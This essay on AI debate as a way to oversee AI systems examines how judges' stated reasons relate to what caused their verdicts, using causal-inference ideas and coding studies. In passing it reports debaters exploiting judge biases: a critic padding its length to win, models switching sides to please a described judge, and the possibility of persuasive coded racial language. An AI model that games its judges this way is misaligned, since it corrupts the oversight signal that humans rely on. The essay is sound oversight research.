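# Coding judges' stated reasons to infer what drove a debate verdict

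## What can a judge's stated reasons show about a verdict?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, human or AI, gives a verdict by choosing between them. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge may choose a side because its evidence was better, or because people of her own party or profession hold that view. One way to find out which is to ask her for reasons, sort them into categories using a written set of rules (a codebook), and count how many fall into each. How much we can learn from the counts depends on what a stated reason is and what it means for something to influence a verdict. Here, a stated reason is anything a judge says or writes to explain a verdict, during the debate or after it.

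### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every relevant consideration herself, but she does not need to, because the agents have narrowed the dispute to a point she can assess.

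The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as their reward. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, honest argument is the winning strategy and the agents will learn it in training. Some experiments with people are encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human debaters argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges reached the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions.

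Those stories gave judges little reason to act on group loyalty. They were science fiction, and in 91 percent of the debates the judge began within five points of even odds. People already hold convictions about public controversies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who held strong prior beliefs, and found the largest gain in accuracy among those whose beliefs were mainstream. Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether group loyalty contributed to that result.

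### Why group loyalty makes a poor training signal

Since the verdict is the reward, the agents learn to do whatever wins verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe an example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also somewhat restricted what the critic could explain.

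Debaters could also exploit a judge's group loyalty. If she sides with her party, the easiest way to win is to present an answer as her party's answer, and an agent will learn to do this whether the answer is true or false. Language models can already adapt to a judge in roughly this way. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told four models about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own earlier answers, then let them choose which side of a moral or political question to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

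A verdict driven by loyalty provides information about the judge but hardly any about the question, since judges from two rival groups would reward opposite answers after reading the same transcript. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. That model would presumably learn the loyalty too.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a call for experiments on the human side of AI training, Irving and Askell (2019) list in-group bias among the reasons people's direct answers may mislead an AI system. They worry that a system could learn to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing. They describe debate as an amplifier: a biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater exposes the bias may end up with fairer debates, while one who enjoys having it confirmed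 will end up with worse ones. They do not know which kind of judge most people would be, and finding out would probably require some way of telling what drove a verdict.

### What it means to influence a verdict

A factor influenced a verdict if the verdict would have been different without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a notation for this idea, which he credits largely to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the verdict that judge $u$ would give with the factor present, and $Y_c(u)$ the verdict that she would give without it. The effect of the factor on that judge is

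$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

If a verdict for side B counts as 1 and a verdict for side A as 0, a factor's effect is 1 when it changes the judge's verdict from A to B, −1 when it changes the verdict from B to A, and 0 when the verdict stays the same.

An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. Removing a union's endorsement from a debate may have a different effect from replacing it with a rival union's endorsement. The factor must also be something that could have been different for the same person. For example, Holland argues that schooling can cause a student's test score but the student's race or gender cannot. By that standard, "her identity drove the verdict" is a causal claim only if it concerns something a researcher could add or remove, such as a party label on a source or a sentence that reminds the judge of her membership.

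### Three things that a stated reason can be

Suppose a judge named Ruth grows wheat and belongs to a farmers' union. She reads a debate on whether her country should adopt a carbon tax. Debater A argues for the tax and proposes returning the revenue to households in equal shares. Debater B argues that rural families drive long distances and would pay more than they got back. B also briefly mentions that Ruth's union opposes the tax. Ruth picks B and writes on the form, "Rural families would lose money." A week later, an interviewer asks what decided it, and she answers that B stayed calm while A dodged a question. Suppose also that Ruth would have picked A if B had left out the remark about the union, and that neither the cost argument nor B's manner made any difference.

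In that case, the union's opposition caused the verdict. On the form, Ruth wrote a justification, a consideration that counts in favor of the verdict. It may be an excellent one, and if the figures are right, it counts against the tax regardless of what moved her. In the interview, she gave her theory of what caused the verdict, which can be wrong just as anyone else's theory about her can be.

A judge asked "Why did you choose B?" could give any of these, and judges seldom indicate which they are giving. Researchers can test a justification by asking whether it is true and relevant, and a theory by asking what Ruth would have done under different circumstances. The three may coincide in many verdicts, but researchers cannot assume that they do. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people construct reasons after deciding, and newer evidence that their reports are sometimes accurate.

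Irving and Askell suggest that even if people cannot reliably report the reasoning behind their intuitions about values, they may still be able to make judgments in specific cases, and an AI system can learn from those judgments. AI debate in its basic form takes the same approach, since it trains only on the verdict. This avoids relying on inaccurate explanations, but it means a verdict for B looks the same whether the union argument or the cost argument produced it.

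### Identity and substance

An identity consideration is a reason based on the group membership of the judge, a debater, a source, or the people who hold or gain from a position. Examples are "My union is against it" and "that figure comes from an oil company". A substantive consideration is a reason based on evidence, logic, consequences or an openly stated value that a member of any group could weigh.

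Values should be included because they are a large part of what AI debate is meant to teach. Irving and Askell define human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and with differences between groups taken into account. Ruth might have written that she puts a farmer's freedom to run her own land above a small cut in emissions. A reader who ranks these the other way may want to call that bias, but measuring emissions can't settle what freedom is worth, so a judge who set her values aside could hardly reach a verdict on a tax. Debaters can also reply to a value that the judge states openly. Debater A could answer that drought restricts a farmer's freedom too, whereas if Ruth had written "my union is against it", A could argue only about the union.

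Values cluster by group, so a coder who counted every value typical of a group as an identity consideration would find identity nearly everywhere. Irving and Askell cite research that traces political disagreement to people weighing the same fundamental moral considerations differently. A rough test is to imagine a different group and check whether the reason still applies. Ruth's point about freedom would still apply if the union were a different one, but her point about the union would not. Harder cases, such as "this will hurt farmers", need written coding rules.

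An identity consideration can be a good reason, as when a judge doubts a study because of who paid for it. The distinction between identity and substantive reasons also applies only to what judges write, which may have little to do with what moved them. Ruth, for example, wrote a substantive reason, but her verdict depended on identity.

### Influence against mention

Whether group identity influenced a verdict is a separate question from whether the judge mentioned group identity when explaining it. Together, the two questions give four possible cases.

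| | Judge mentions identity | Judge does not mention identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity influenced the verdict** | Accurate admission | Silent influence |
| **Identity did not influence the verdict** | Mention without influence | Accurate silence |

A judge has made an accurate admission if she writes "I went with my union" and would have chosen the other side had the union never come up. Ruth is a case of silent influence, because the half-sentence moved her and she didn't mention it. She may have been unaware of its effect, or she may have known and preferred not to write it down, and a coder cannot tell which from the form alone. This cell is the most troubling for anyone who wants to train on verdicts, because the stated reasons look sound. A judge who writes about fuel costs and would have picked B whether or not the union came up is a case of accurate silence.

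Judges can mention a factor that did not influence their verdict, and this is easy to overlook. Another member of the same union, Tom, writes, "As a union man I was bound to side with B." He would still pick B if the half-sentence about the union were removed, because the cost argument had convinced him. He may believe that farmers follow their unions and have applied that belief to himself, or he may be declaring an interest. Other judges mention their membership only to say that it didn't decide their verdict ("I'm in the union, but it was the cost that decided me"), and a coder who searches for the word "union" will count them too.

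The definition of influence also puts some awkward cases in Tom's cell. The union's view may have raised his confidence in B from 70 to 80 percent without changing his verdict. Or the union's view and the cost argument may each have been enough to produce a verdict for B. Removing only one would then leave the verdict unchanged, so by the definition neither influenced it, although removing both would have reversed it. Researchers who suspect this have to vary both factors.

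Coders can see whether a judge mentions identity, but not whether identity influenced the judge's verdict. If 20 judges in 100 mention it, the number it influenced could still be anything from none to all 100. Narrowing that range requires assumptions or further evidence about how often judges report what influenced them.

### What an experiment can observe

The rows stay hidden because of what Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Ruth read the transcript with the half-sentence in it, so nobody can also observe the verdict she would have given without it, on the same day and in the same frame of mind. Showing her the shorter version afterwards does not help much, since she remembers the first one. Holland grants that some units come close to permitting the comparison. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off will believe he has seen both outcomes, because he assumes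 that the room stays the same in between and that the first flick doesn't affect the second. An AI judge is more like the light switch than Ruth is, because researchers can give it each version of a debate with no memory of the other, although its answers can still vary between runs.

Researchers cannot measure the effect on an individual human judge, but they can estimate the average effect across judges. This is the mean of $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$ over all judges, which equals the mean of $Y_t$ minus the mean of $Y_c$, so researchers can estimate each mean from a different group of people. Suppose they recruit 200 members of Ruth's union and randomly assign 100 to read the transcript with the half-sentence and 100 to read it without. The half-sentence is then a planted influence, a feature that researchers add to some debates at random to measure its average effect. If 60 of the first hundred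 choose B and 45 of the second do, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. Researchers cannot tell from this result whether the half-sentence changed Ruth's verdict, or how many verdicts it changed. It may have moved 15 in every hundred judges to B, or it may have moved 25 to B and 10 others, irritated by the union, to A.

Irving and Askell point to an experiment of this type on group identity. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomized whether the name sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. The experiment satisfies Holland's condition because a researcher can change the name on a résumé but cannot change an applicant's race. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate, because at least some judges might see an argument against a candidate as plainly racist if it relied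 on the name.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted rhetorical devices in AI debates about detective stories. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Four devices (anchoring, fallacies, jargon and wordiness) together shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure does not show how much rhetoric shifts verdicts in general. They could not establish an effect for any single device.

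### Why researchers ask for reasons anyway

Liu and colleagues needed several hundred people to establish one pooled average. A written explanation takes a judge a few minutes, and researchers can collect one from every judge in an experiment they are already running. Researchers also can't use an average effect of 15 points to decide whether to keep Ruth's verdict as training data, whereas her own explanation, despite its faults, is at least about that verdict.

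The strongest argument for asking judges for their reasons is that an experiment can measure only the effects of features that researchers thought to plant in the transcripts. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts about whether two classes of problems in theoretical computer science are probably equal. The lay judge picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't realize this, and so never corrected a mistake that was easy to correct. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. Hardly anyone would have thought to plant that misreading in half the transcripts, but a judge can reveal it by explaining how she understood the question. Researchers can then test whether it changes other people's verdicts.

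## What have AI debate experiments learned from judges' explanations?

No published study appears to have coded AI debate judges' reasons by whether they involve group identity. The closest is the experiment in which Liu and colleagues planted rhetorical devices in debates and coded what judges wrote about their verdicts. In earlier experiments, researchers used judges' explanations mainly to work out why the judges had gone wrong, or collected the explanations but analyzed the debaters' arguments instead.

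### Diagnosing wrong verdicts

In the reading-comprehension debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges gave reasons both during and after the debate. On each of her turns, the judge stated how probable she thought each answer was and could write up to 750 characters to the debaters. She could ask a question, explain how she understood the dispute so far, or tell one side what it still had to prove. When she ended the debate, she and both debaters learned the correct answer and then filled in a feedback form with ratings and written observations.

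The researchers revealed the answer first because they wanted judges to learn from their mistakes and become as accurate as possible. Doing so makes the forms less useful as evidence of what drove the verdict. A judge who has just found out she was wrong may remember the argument she trusted as less convincing than it seemed at the time. Her comments during the debate avoid this problem, but the debaters read them and could adapt to them.

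Michael and colleagues used the forms to help analyze their results. They reviewed every session with human debaters that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong, using as many tags as applied. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates. The most common tag, at 46 percent, was for an honest debater who failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38 percent of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 17 percent, the judge misread the question, as the lay judge did in the debate that Irving and Askell describe.

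The researchers tagged two debates, 8 percent of the mistakes, as "Judge bias/pathos," which they define as a judge being persuaded by rhetoric and style. They gave another three debates a related tag, for judges who decided based on superficial behavior.

These tags cover only errors. Some judges in the about 130 debates that ended in a correct verdict may also have been persuaded by style, since an honest debater can be eloquent too. Without tags for those debates, nobody can say whether style swayed judges more often when they were wrong. If it also swayed 8 percent of the judges who were right, it would have influenced verdicts without making them less accurate on average.

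A tag is also the researchers' theory of what caused a mistake, rather than a reason the judge stated. They formed it knowing the correct answer and having the full transcript, so they could identify causes that a judge could not report, such as overlooking an argument. But nobody reran the debates with the suspected cause removed, so the theory could be wrong.

The judges began with no strong opinion about the stories, so group loyalty had little opportunity to affect their verdicts. Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. They also hid the participants' identities from each other until everyone had submitted the form, a sensible precaution because the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to one university debate team.

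The tags were useful for improving the procedure. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, and in 8 percent she had ended it immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer her latest reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

### Judges with strong beliefs

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is a more promising place to look for group identity. From 650 survey respondents, the researchers selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with skeptical ones. They counted as skeptical anyone who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Attitudes like these often correlate with political affiliation, so a judge could plausibly have sided with her group.

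Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated her confidence. She then read three rounds of argument, from either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and wrote a comment of at least 50 characters after each round. Finally, she gave a second verdict and explained it in her own words. The researchers say they wanted the explanations to capture patterns in the judges' reasoning and changes in their beliefs. They kept 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, which should have produced nearly 900 final explanations.

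The researchers' qualitative analysis covers the arguments that judges read. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how heavily each argument relied on different persuasion strategies. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence for 67 percent of the claims in debates, whether the judge was mainstream or skeptical. Strategies such as building rapport or encouraging empathy were rare. The researchers conclude that the debaters relied more on evidence than on emotion.

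This finding doesn't show what moved the judges. The debate Ruth read would also score as mostly evidence, even though the half-sentence about her union decided her verdict.

The researchers' sample transcripts include justifications from four human judges. All four had changed their minds, so their justifications are illustrations and cannot show what judges typically wrote. None of the four mentions a group, but two of the justifications show how much a coder could miss by reading only the final explanation.

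In one session, a skeptical judge started out 75 percent confident that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the COVID-19 virus, which was correct. A single adviser argued that the claim was false. After the last round, the judge commented that this was good to hear and that the spread of COVID-19 had been overrated. The judge then switched to the wrong answer with complete confidence, explaining that otherwise the virus would have spread more. This justification is substantive, since anyone could weigh whether the virus would have spread more if air conditioning carried it. But the earlier comment suggests that the judge may have welcomed the adviser's conclusion because it fitted an existing belief. A coder would have to read both the comment and the justification to suspect this, and even then could not confirm it.

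In another session, a judge with mainstream beliefs commented after the first round that she wore a mask consistently at work. The adviser replied by suggesting that someone who already wore a mask could reduce the risk further with eye protection. The judge reached the correct verdict. In her justification, she credited the adviser's "solid evidence and studies" but did not mention her own mask-wearing, which the adviser had used in its argument.

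Anyone who coded the full set would also have to consider how the researchers chose the judges. Only 51 of the 68 went on to judge debates, and the researchers selected them partly for "well-articulated reasoning". People who write careful explanations may be more likely to cite evidence and less likely to write "my side is against it", regardless of what drove their verdicts. Identity considerations might therefore be rarer in these justifications than among judges in general. The researchers have released data from the study, so others could code the justifications if the release includes them.

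### Planting rhetorical devices in debates

Liu and colleagues could compare what judges wrote with influences the researchers had planted. They generated debates about four detective stories, each with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters described the facts, made their accusations, and then rebutted each other. Judges read the debate but not the story, and received a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

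The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include one of four devices:

- In the anchoring version, the debater organized its later arguments around facts from its opening statement.
- In the fallacy version, it used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization.
- In the jargon version, it used technical or legal language that added nothing to the argument.
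- In the wordy version, it said more than it needed to.

The other side's text stayed the same. Each device appeared on the culprit's side in some debates and on the innocent suspect's side in others, so researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right. This produced 64 manipulated debates, plus one plain debate for each story. The analysis included 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate and 72 who had read a plain one.

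These devices may not all have been purely rhetorical. The wordy version also contained an additional supporting reason, so a judge who preferred it may have been responding partly to substance.

To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues used a logistic model of the probability that a judge chooses side A, the side that speaks first:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y_i = 1) = \alpha + \beta X_i.$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if judge $i$ chooses side A, and $X_i$ is 1 if side A uses the device, −1 if side B uses it, and 0 in a plain debate. The shift towards the side with the device is

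$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. The same figure can be found directly from the verdicts. Judges chose side A in 66.9 percent of debates where A used the device and in 49.7 percent of debates where B used it. Half of the difference gives the pooled shift of 8.6 percentage points.

In the plain debates, though, 70.8 percent of judges chose side A, slightly more than when A used a device. With only 72 judges, the difference could easily be chance. But it makes the experiment better evidence that verdicts depend on which side uses a device than that a debater gains by adding one to a plain argument.

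### What the judges wrote

After choosing a side and rating her confidence, each judge could explain her reasoning in a text box. The researchers asked about bias only later, so the explanations were not responses to a hint that something was wrong with the debate. The box was optional, and a third of the judges left it empty. Three others wrote in a language other than English, which left 242 explanations to code.

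Judges who chose to explain their verdicts may have differed from those who did not. In the manipulated debates, 62 percent of the judges with coded explanations sided with the debater who used the device, compared with about 52 percent of the others. A gap this size could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the explanations represent every judge's reasoning.

Two researchers developed the codebook from the explanations. They read the first dozen, wrote a tag for each kind of reasoning they found, and added a tag whenever significantly new reasoning appeared. They coded all the explanations independently, then met to resolve their disagreements. They assigned each explanation one main reason, and a second where necessary. The main reasons were distributed as follows.

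| Main reason | What the judge relied on | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Access, timeline or alibi | 92 |
| Physical evidence | Objects or material traces | 56 |
| Behavior | Conduct or appearance that seemed suspicious | 38 |
| Argument | How well the sides argued, apart from the case | 17 |
| Gut feeling | A hunch, or no stated basis | 17 |
| Character | Motive, character or sympathy | 11 |
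| Inconsistency | A contradiction in a story or testimony | 9 |
| Personal | The judge's own circumstances | 2 |

The researchers also recorded whether the judge expressed uncertainty, what task she seemed to think she was doing, and whether she alluded to any bias or flaw in how the debaters argued. Before they met, they agreed on 80 percent of the main reasons and 80 percent of the bias codes, though these figures are not corrected for chance agreement. They resolved the remaining disagreements in both categories, counting a match on either the main or the second reason as agreement.

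More than three quarters of the judges gave opportunity, physical evidence or behavior as their main reason, all sensible reasons when solving a detective story. Yet in the manipulated debates, these judges sided with the debater who used the device 66 percent of the time (69 percent for physical evidence, 67 percent for opportunity and 62 percent for behavior). Judges who gave any other main reason did so 47 percent of the time (22 of 47 cases). A judge can explain her verdict entirely in terms of the case even when the wording of an argument helped produce it.

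### Whether judges noticed the devices

The researchers could assign a bias code to 194 explanations from manipulated debates. In 13 of these, the judge alluded directly to a bias. The mention rate, which is the share of judges whose stated reasons refer to a given factor, was therefore 7 percent. In another 19, the judge named a flaw in the reasoning that did not concern the evidence. In the other 162, the judge did neither.

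| What the judge wrote | Sided with the debater who used the device |
|---|---|
| Alluded directly to a bias | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Named a flaw in the reasoning | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Did neither | 104 of 162 (64%) |

Judges who alluded to a bias followed the device about as often as judges who said nothing about it. Only 13 judges alluded to a bias, too few to establish that awareness offers no protection. The 95 percent confidence interval for their rate runs from about 32 to 86 percent. The lower rate among judges who named a flaw could also be chance, since two more verdicts for the device in that group would have raised it to 58 percent.

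A judge could also side with the debater who used the device without being moved by it. That debater might have had the stronger case, and many of the judges would have chosen the same side without the device. On their own, these percentages put only loose limits on how many verdicts the devices changed.

A judge's comment that seems to allude to bias may not be about the planted device. One judge said side B was more persuasive because it pointed out that a suspect's baggy suit had large pockets, and chose side B, which was the wordy side. Liu and colleagues coded this comment as naming a flaw in the reasoning, although the judge was praising the argument. Another judge said side B's accusation was "much more direct" and correctly chose side B over the side with the device. The researchers suggest that this judge had noticed the device without naming it, but the judge may simply have been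 praising a clear argument.

Hardly any judges mentioned bias unprompted, but about half reported it when asked directly. When the researchers later defined bias in the questionnaire and asked how noticeable it had been, 55 percent of the judges who had read a manipulated debate reported some, as did 49 percent of those who had read a plain one. Neither the unprompted mentions nor the answers to the direct question are a good measure of how many judges had detected a device.

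The questionnaire also asked which side had seemed more biased. Of the judges who had read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly picked out the side with the device. They had sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent among the other judges, a statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But judges answered this question after giving their verdict, so a judge who had already rejected a side for some other reason might have been more inclined to call it biased. The judges who identified the side with the device were no better at finding the culprit (52 percent correct, against 51 percent for the others).

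### Physical evidence and accuracy

In the coded explanations, judges who cited physical evidence as their main reason were correct 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for judges who gave other main reasons. But judges cited physical evidence mainly in the two stories that were easiest to solve, which may explain the difference. If considering physical evidence did make judges more accurate, directing their attention to it could improve debate, a possibility that Liu and colleagues raise.

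| Story | Correct when citing physical evidence | Correct when giving another main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The other two stories together | 2 of 3 (67%) | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All stories | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

More than half of the 31-point gap arose because the judges who cited physical evidence had read easier stories. If every judge had been as accurate as the average for the story she read, those who cited physical evidence would still have been correct about 67 percent of the time, against 49 percent for the rest. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, the judges who cited physical evidence did somewhat worse than those who didn't.

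The rest of the gap comes almost entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose coat pockets were large enough to hide a necklace. The main clue against the guest was therefore the heel marks, and the main clue against the colonel was his opportunity to steal. A judge would naturally cite the best justification available for her verdict, even if something else had convinced her. Of the 13 judges who gave opportunity as their main reason, only 2 were correct.

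In this story, then, coding the judge's reason is close to coding her verdict. The code records which side's argument she repeated, but not whether that argument persuaded her or she adopted it after choosing, which is what researchers would need to find out. The same problem would arise in a political debate if one side's best argument was about costs and the other's was about a union.

The side that accused the culprit also spoke first in both of the easier stories and second in both of the harder ones. Liu and colleagues found that judges were correct 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, and they interpret this as an effect of position. But the order never changed within a story, so the difference could also be due to the stories. Across all the debates, judges chose the first speaker 61 percent of the time. The coders added a tag for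 each significantly new kind of reasoning, yet the codebook has no category for speaking first, so if it did help a debater, the judges seem not to have given it as a reason.

### A judge who identified with a suspect

One judge's explanation comes close to citing identity as a reason. The judge saw little evidence against either of two porters and wrote, "I am a more reserved person, so I can identify with porter 3's demeanor." The judge added, "So I'm being biased", and chose the wrong side.

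This judge admitted favoring someone because they shared a reserved temperament, but reserved people are not a group with a stake in the verdict. It is also unclear whether the sympathy affected the decision, because the judge said there was too little evidence and called the choice a guess. The sympathy may have broken a tie, or the judge may have thought of it while trying to explain the guess.

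Liu and colleagues coded the explanation as a gut feeling, which is reasonable because the judge also described the choice as going with "my gut". But it would also have fitted their category for reasoning from the judge's own circumstances. Someone who looked only at the totals would not know that one of the hunches mentioned identifying with a suspect. Two researchers interested in how people solve detective stories had little reason to separate that from other hunches. If they had been studying group loyalty, they would have needed a category for it and a rule for explanations that also mention a hunch.

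The debates gave judges few occasions to write anything of that kind, because the planted devices were rhetorical and none of them told a judge what her party, profession or union thought. People may be more willing to admit that they liked a clear argument than that they followed their party, or they may find party loyalty easier to recognize in themselves than the effect of a few extra sentences. So we can't assume that judges would mention group identity at the same 7 percent rate. To measure how often they would, researchers would have to plant a group's endorsement, as in the example of Ruth's union, and code the judges' explanations for any reference to it.

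## How can a judge's reasons be collected?

Researchers can ask a judge to say her thoughts aloud while she reads a debate, to explain her verdict in writing after she gives it, or to answer fixed questions about her reasons. The methods differ mainly in timing and in how much they prompt her. Reporting her thoughts while she is still deciding may change her decision, an effect psychologists call reactivity. If she reports them after the verdict, the reporting can't change it, but she may have forgotten what she thought or may fill the gaps with plausible reasons.

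Ruth's debate about the carbon tax can illustrate each method. Suppose it has six written turns. Debater A opens with the tax and the equal payments to households, and B replies with the cost to rural families. A answers that most households would gain, because wealthy households burn the most fuel. B asks what a farm family with two trucks would pay, and mentions in passing that Ruth's union opposes the tax. A describes what drought does to crops but gives no figure. B calmly repeats the question. As before, Ruth chooses B because of the remark about the union.

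### Thinking aloud

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while doing a task, under the instruction to voice her thoughts without explaining them. Ruth's instructions might read:

> Please say aloud whatever you are thinking while you read each turn and make up your mind. Talk as if you were alone in the room. You don't need to explain your thoughts or put them in order.

If Ruth fell silent, a researcher would say only, "Please keep talking." On the recording, she might remark during B's first turn that it is forty miles to town, murmur "huh, the union's against it" during B's second, and complain that A hasn't answered. At the end she might say, "B, then." A coder would learn that she noticed the remark about the union, and when, which the coder couldn't tell from her written form, though she never says that it decided anything.

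Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out the theory behind this kind of instruction. They argue that researchers who record what people say need some account of how people come to say it. In their account, a person's short-term memory holds whatever she is attending to, up to a handful of familiar items at a time, and she can report these directly. As her attention moves on, new items push out the old ones. Only some of the old ones pass into long-term memory, and she has to retrieve those before she can report them.

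People can report the intermediate results they attend to while thinking. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say each one, such as 315, as it comes up. Someone adding 3 and 4 gets 7 straight from memory and has nothing to report in between. The same is true of recognizing something familiar, which can take a tenth of a second or less, and of any skill that practice has made automatic. If Ruth recognized her union's name and immediately warmed to B, she might have nothing to report except the name.

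Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization, according to how much work a person has to do before she speaks:

- At Level 1, she says thoughts that are already in words.
- At Level 2, she puts into words a thought that had another form, such as an image.
- At Level 3, she does something further with her thoughts, such as picking out those of a requested kind, drawing inferences from them or explaining them.

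They predict that Level 1 will not disturb a task and that Level 2 may slow it down. Level 3 can change how a person does the task, because explaining a step requires her to attend to information she would otherwise have ignored.

Two of the experiments they review illustrate the difference. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size or color, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer. In the other, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up, people who stated their reasons silently to themselves also improved, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than speaking.

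The instruction that protects the verdict therefore makes reasons harder to code. Ericsson and Simon observe that people who think aloud generally do not mention their motives or reasons unless instructed to. A coder working from Ruth's recording would have to infer her reasons from what she reacted to and in what order. Asking her to add a "because" to each remark would make the coding easier, but she would then be explaining her thoughts rather than thinking aloud.

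### Does thinking aloud change the decision?

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the prediction with 24 students. The students solved anagrams, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, completed visual patterns, and worked out which gamble in a pair had the higher expected payoff. Each student did all four tasks, but thought aloud on only one and worked in silence on another.

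| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud, compared with silence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Mental addition | 14 points lower | 7% longer (not significant) |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Visual patterns | No significant change | 7% longer (not significant) |

Ericsson and Simon's theory was wrong about which tasks thinking aloud would affect. The gambles used numbers that students could easily say, so thinking aloud should not have affected accuracy. The visual patterns were hard to put into words, yet they were the only task with no significant change in either accuracy or time. Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have worked harder on the gambles because someone could hear their mistakes, and that speaking may have competed with addition for limited memory. They call both explanations speculative.

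Choosing between two debaters is more like choosing between two gambles than like solving an anagram, so this result is a warning for debate research. However, only six students did each task under each condition, though each answered 45 test problems.

A much larger body of evidence favors the theory. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down. One of the three authors had proposed the theory, but the finding draws on many other researchers' experiments.

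The two results are compatible, because an average near zero can include tasks that thinking aloud improves and tasks that it impairs. Russo and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy when they pooled their own four tasks. Thinking aloud is probably safe for a typical task, but researchers cannot assume that judging a debate is typical. They also need to measure something other than accuracy. If thinking aloud leads ten judges to switch from A to B and ten others from B to A, the number of correct verdicts may stay the same. On a question like the carbon tax, there may be no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

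Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. In one, you pass the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. Many people think of first before realizing that it is second. In a study of 99 people on a university campus, 47 thought aloud and the rest worked in silence. The researchers detected no difference in the answers, but with groups of this size they could easily have missed a small one. A second study recorded 102 people thinking aloud online but had no silent group, so it can't show whether thinking aloud changes people's answers.

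The recordings captured changes of mind that the answers alone would not have shown, as when someone began with "1st obviously" and then corrected it. People also reconsidered and still got questions wrong, and 28.5 percent of the tempting wrong answers in the campus study came with signs of reflection. In about 27 percent of those recordings, people mentioned without being asked that they had seen at least one of the questions before, and they did much better on the test than the others. A judge who thinks aloud could likewise mention something that researchers had not thought to ask about, such as her union membership.

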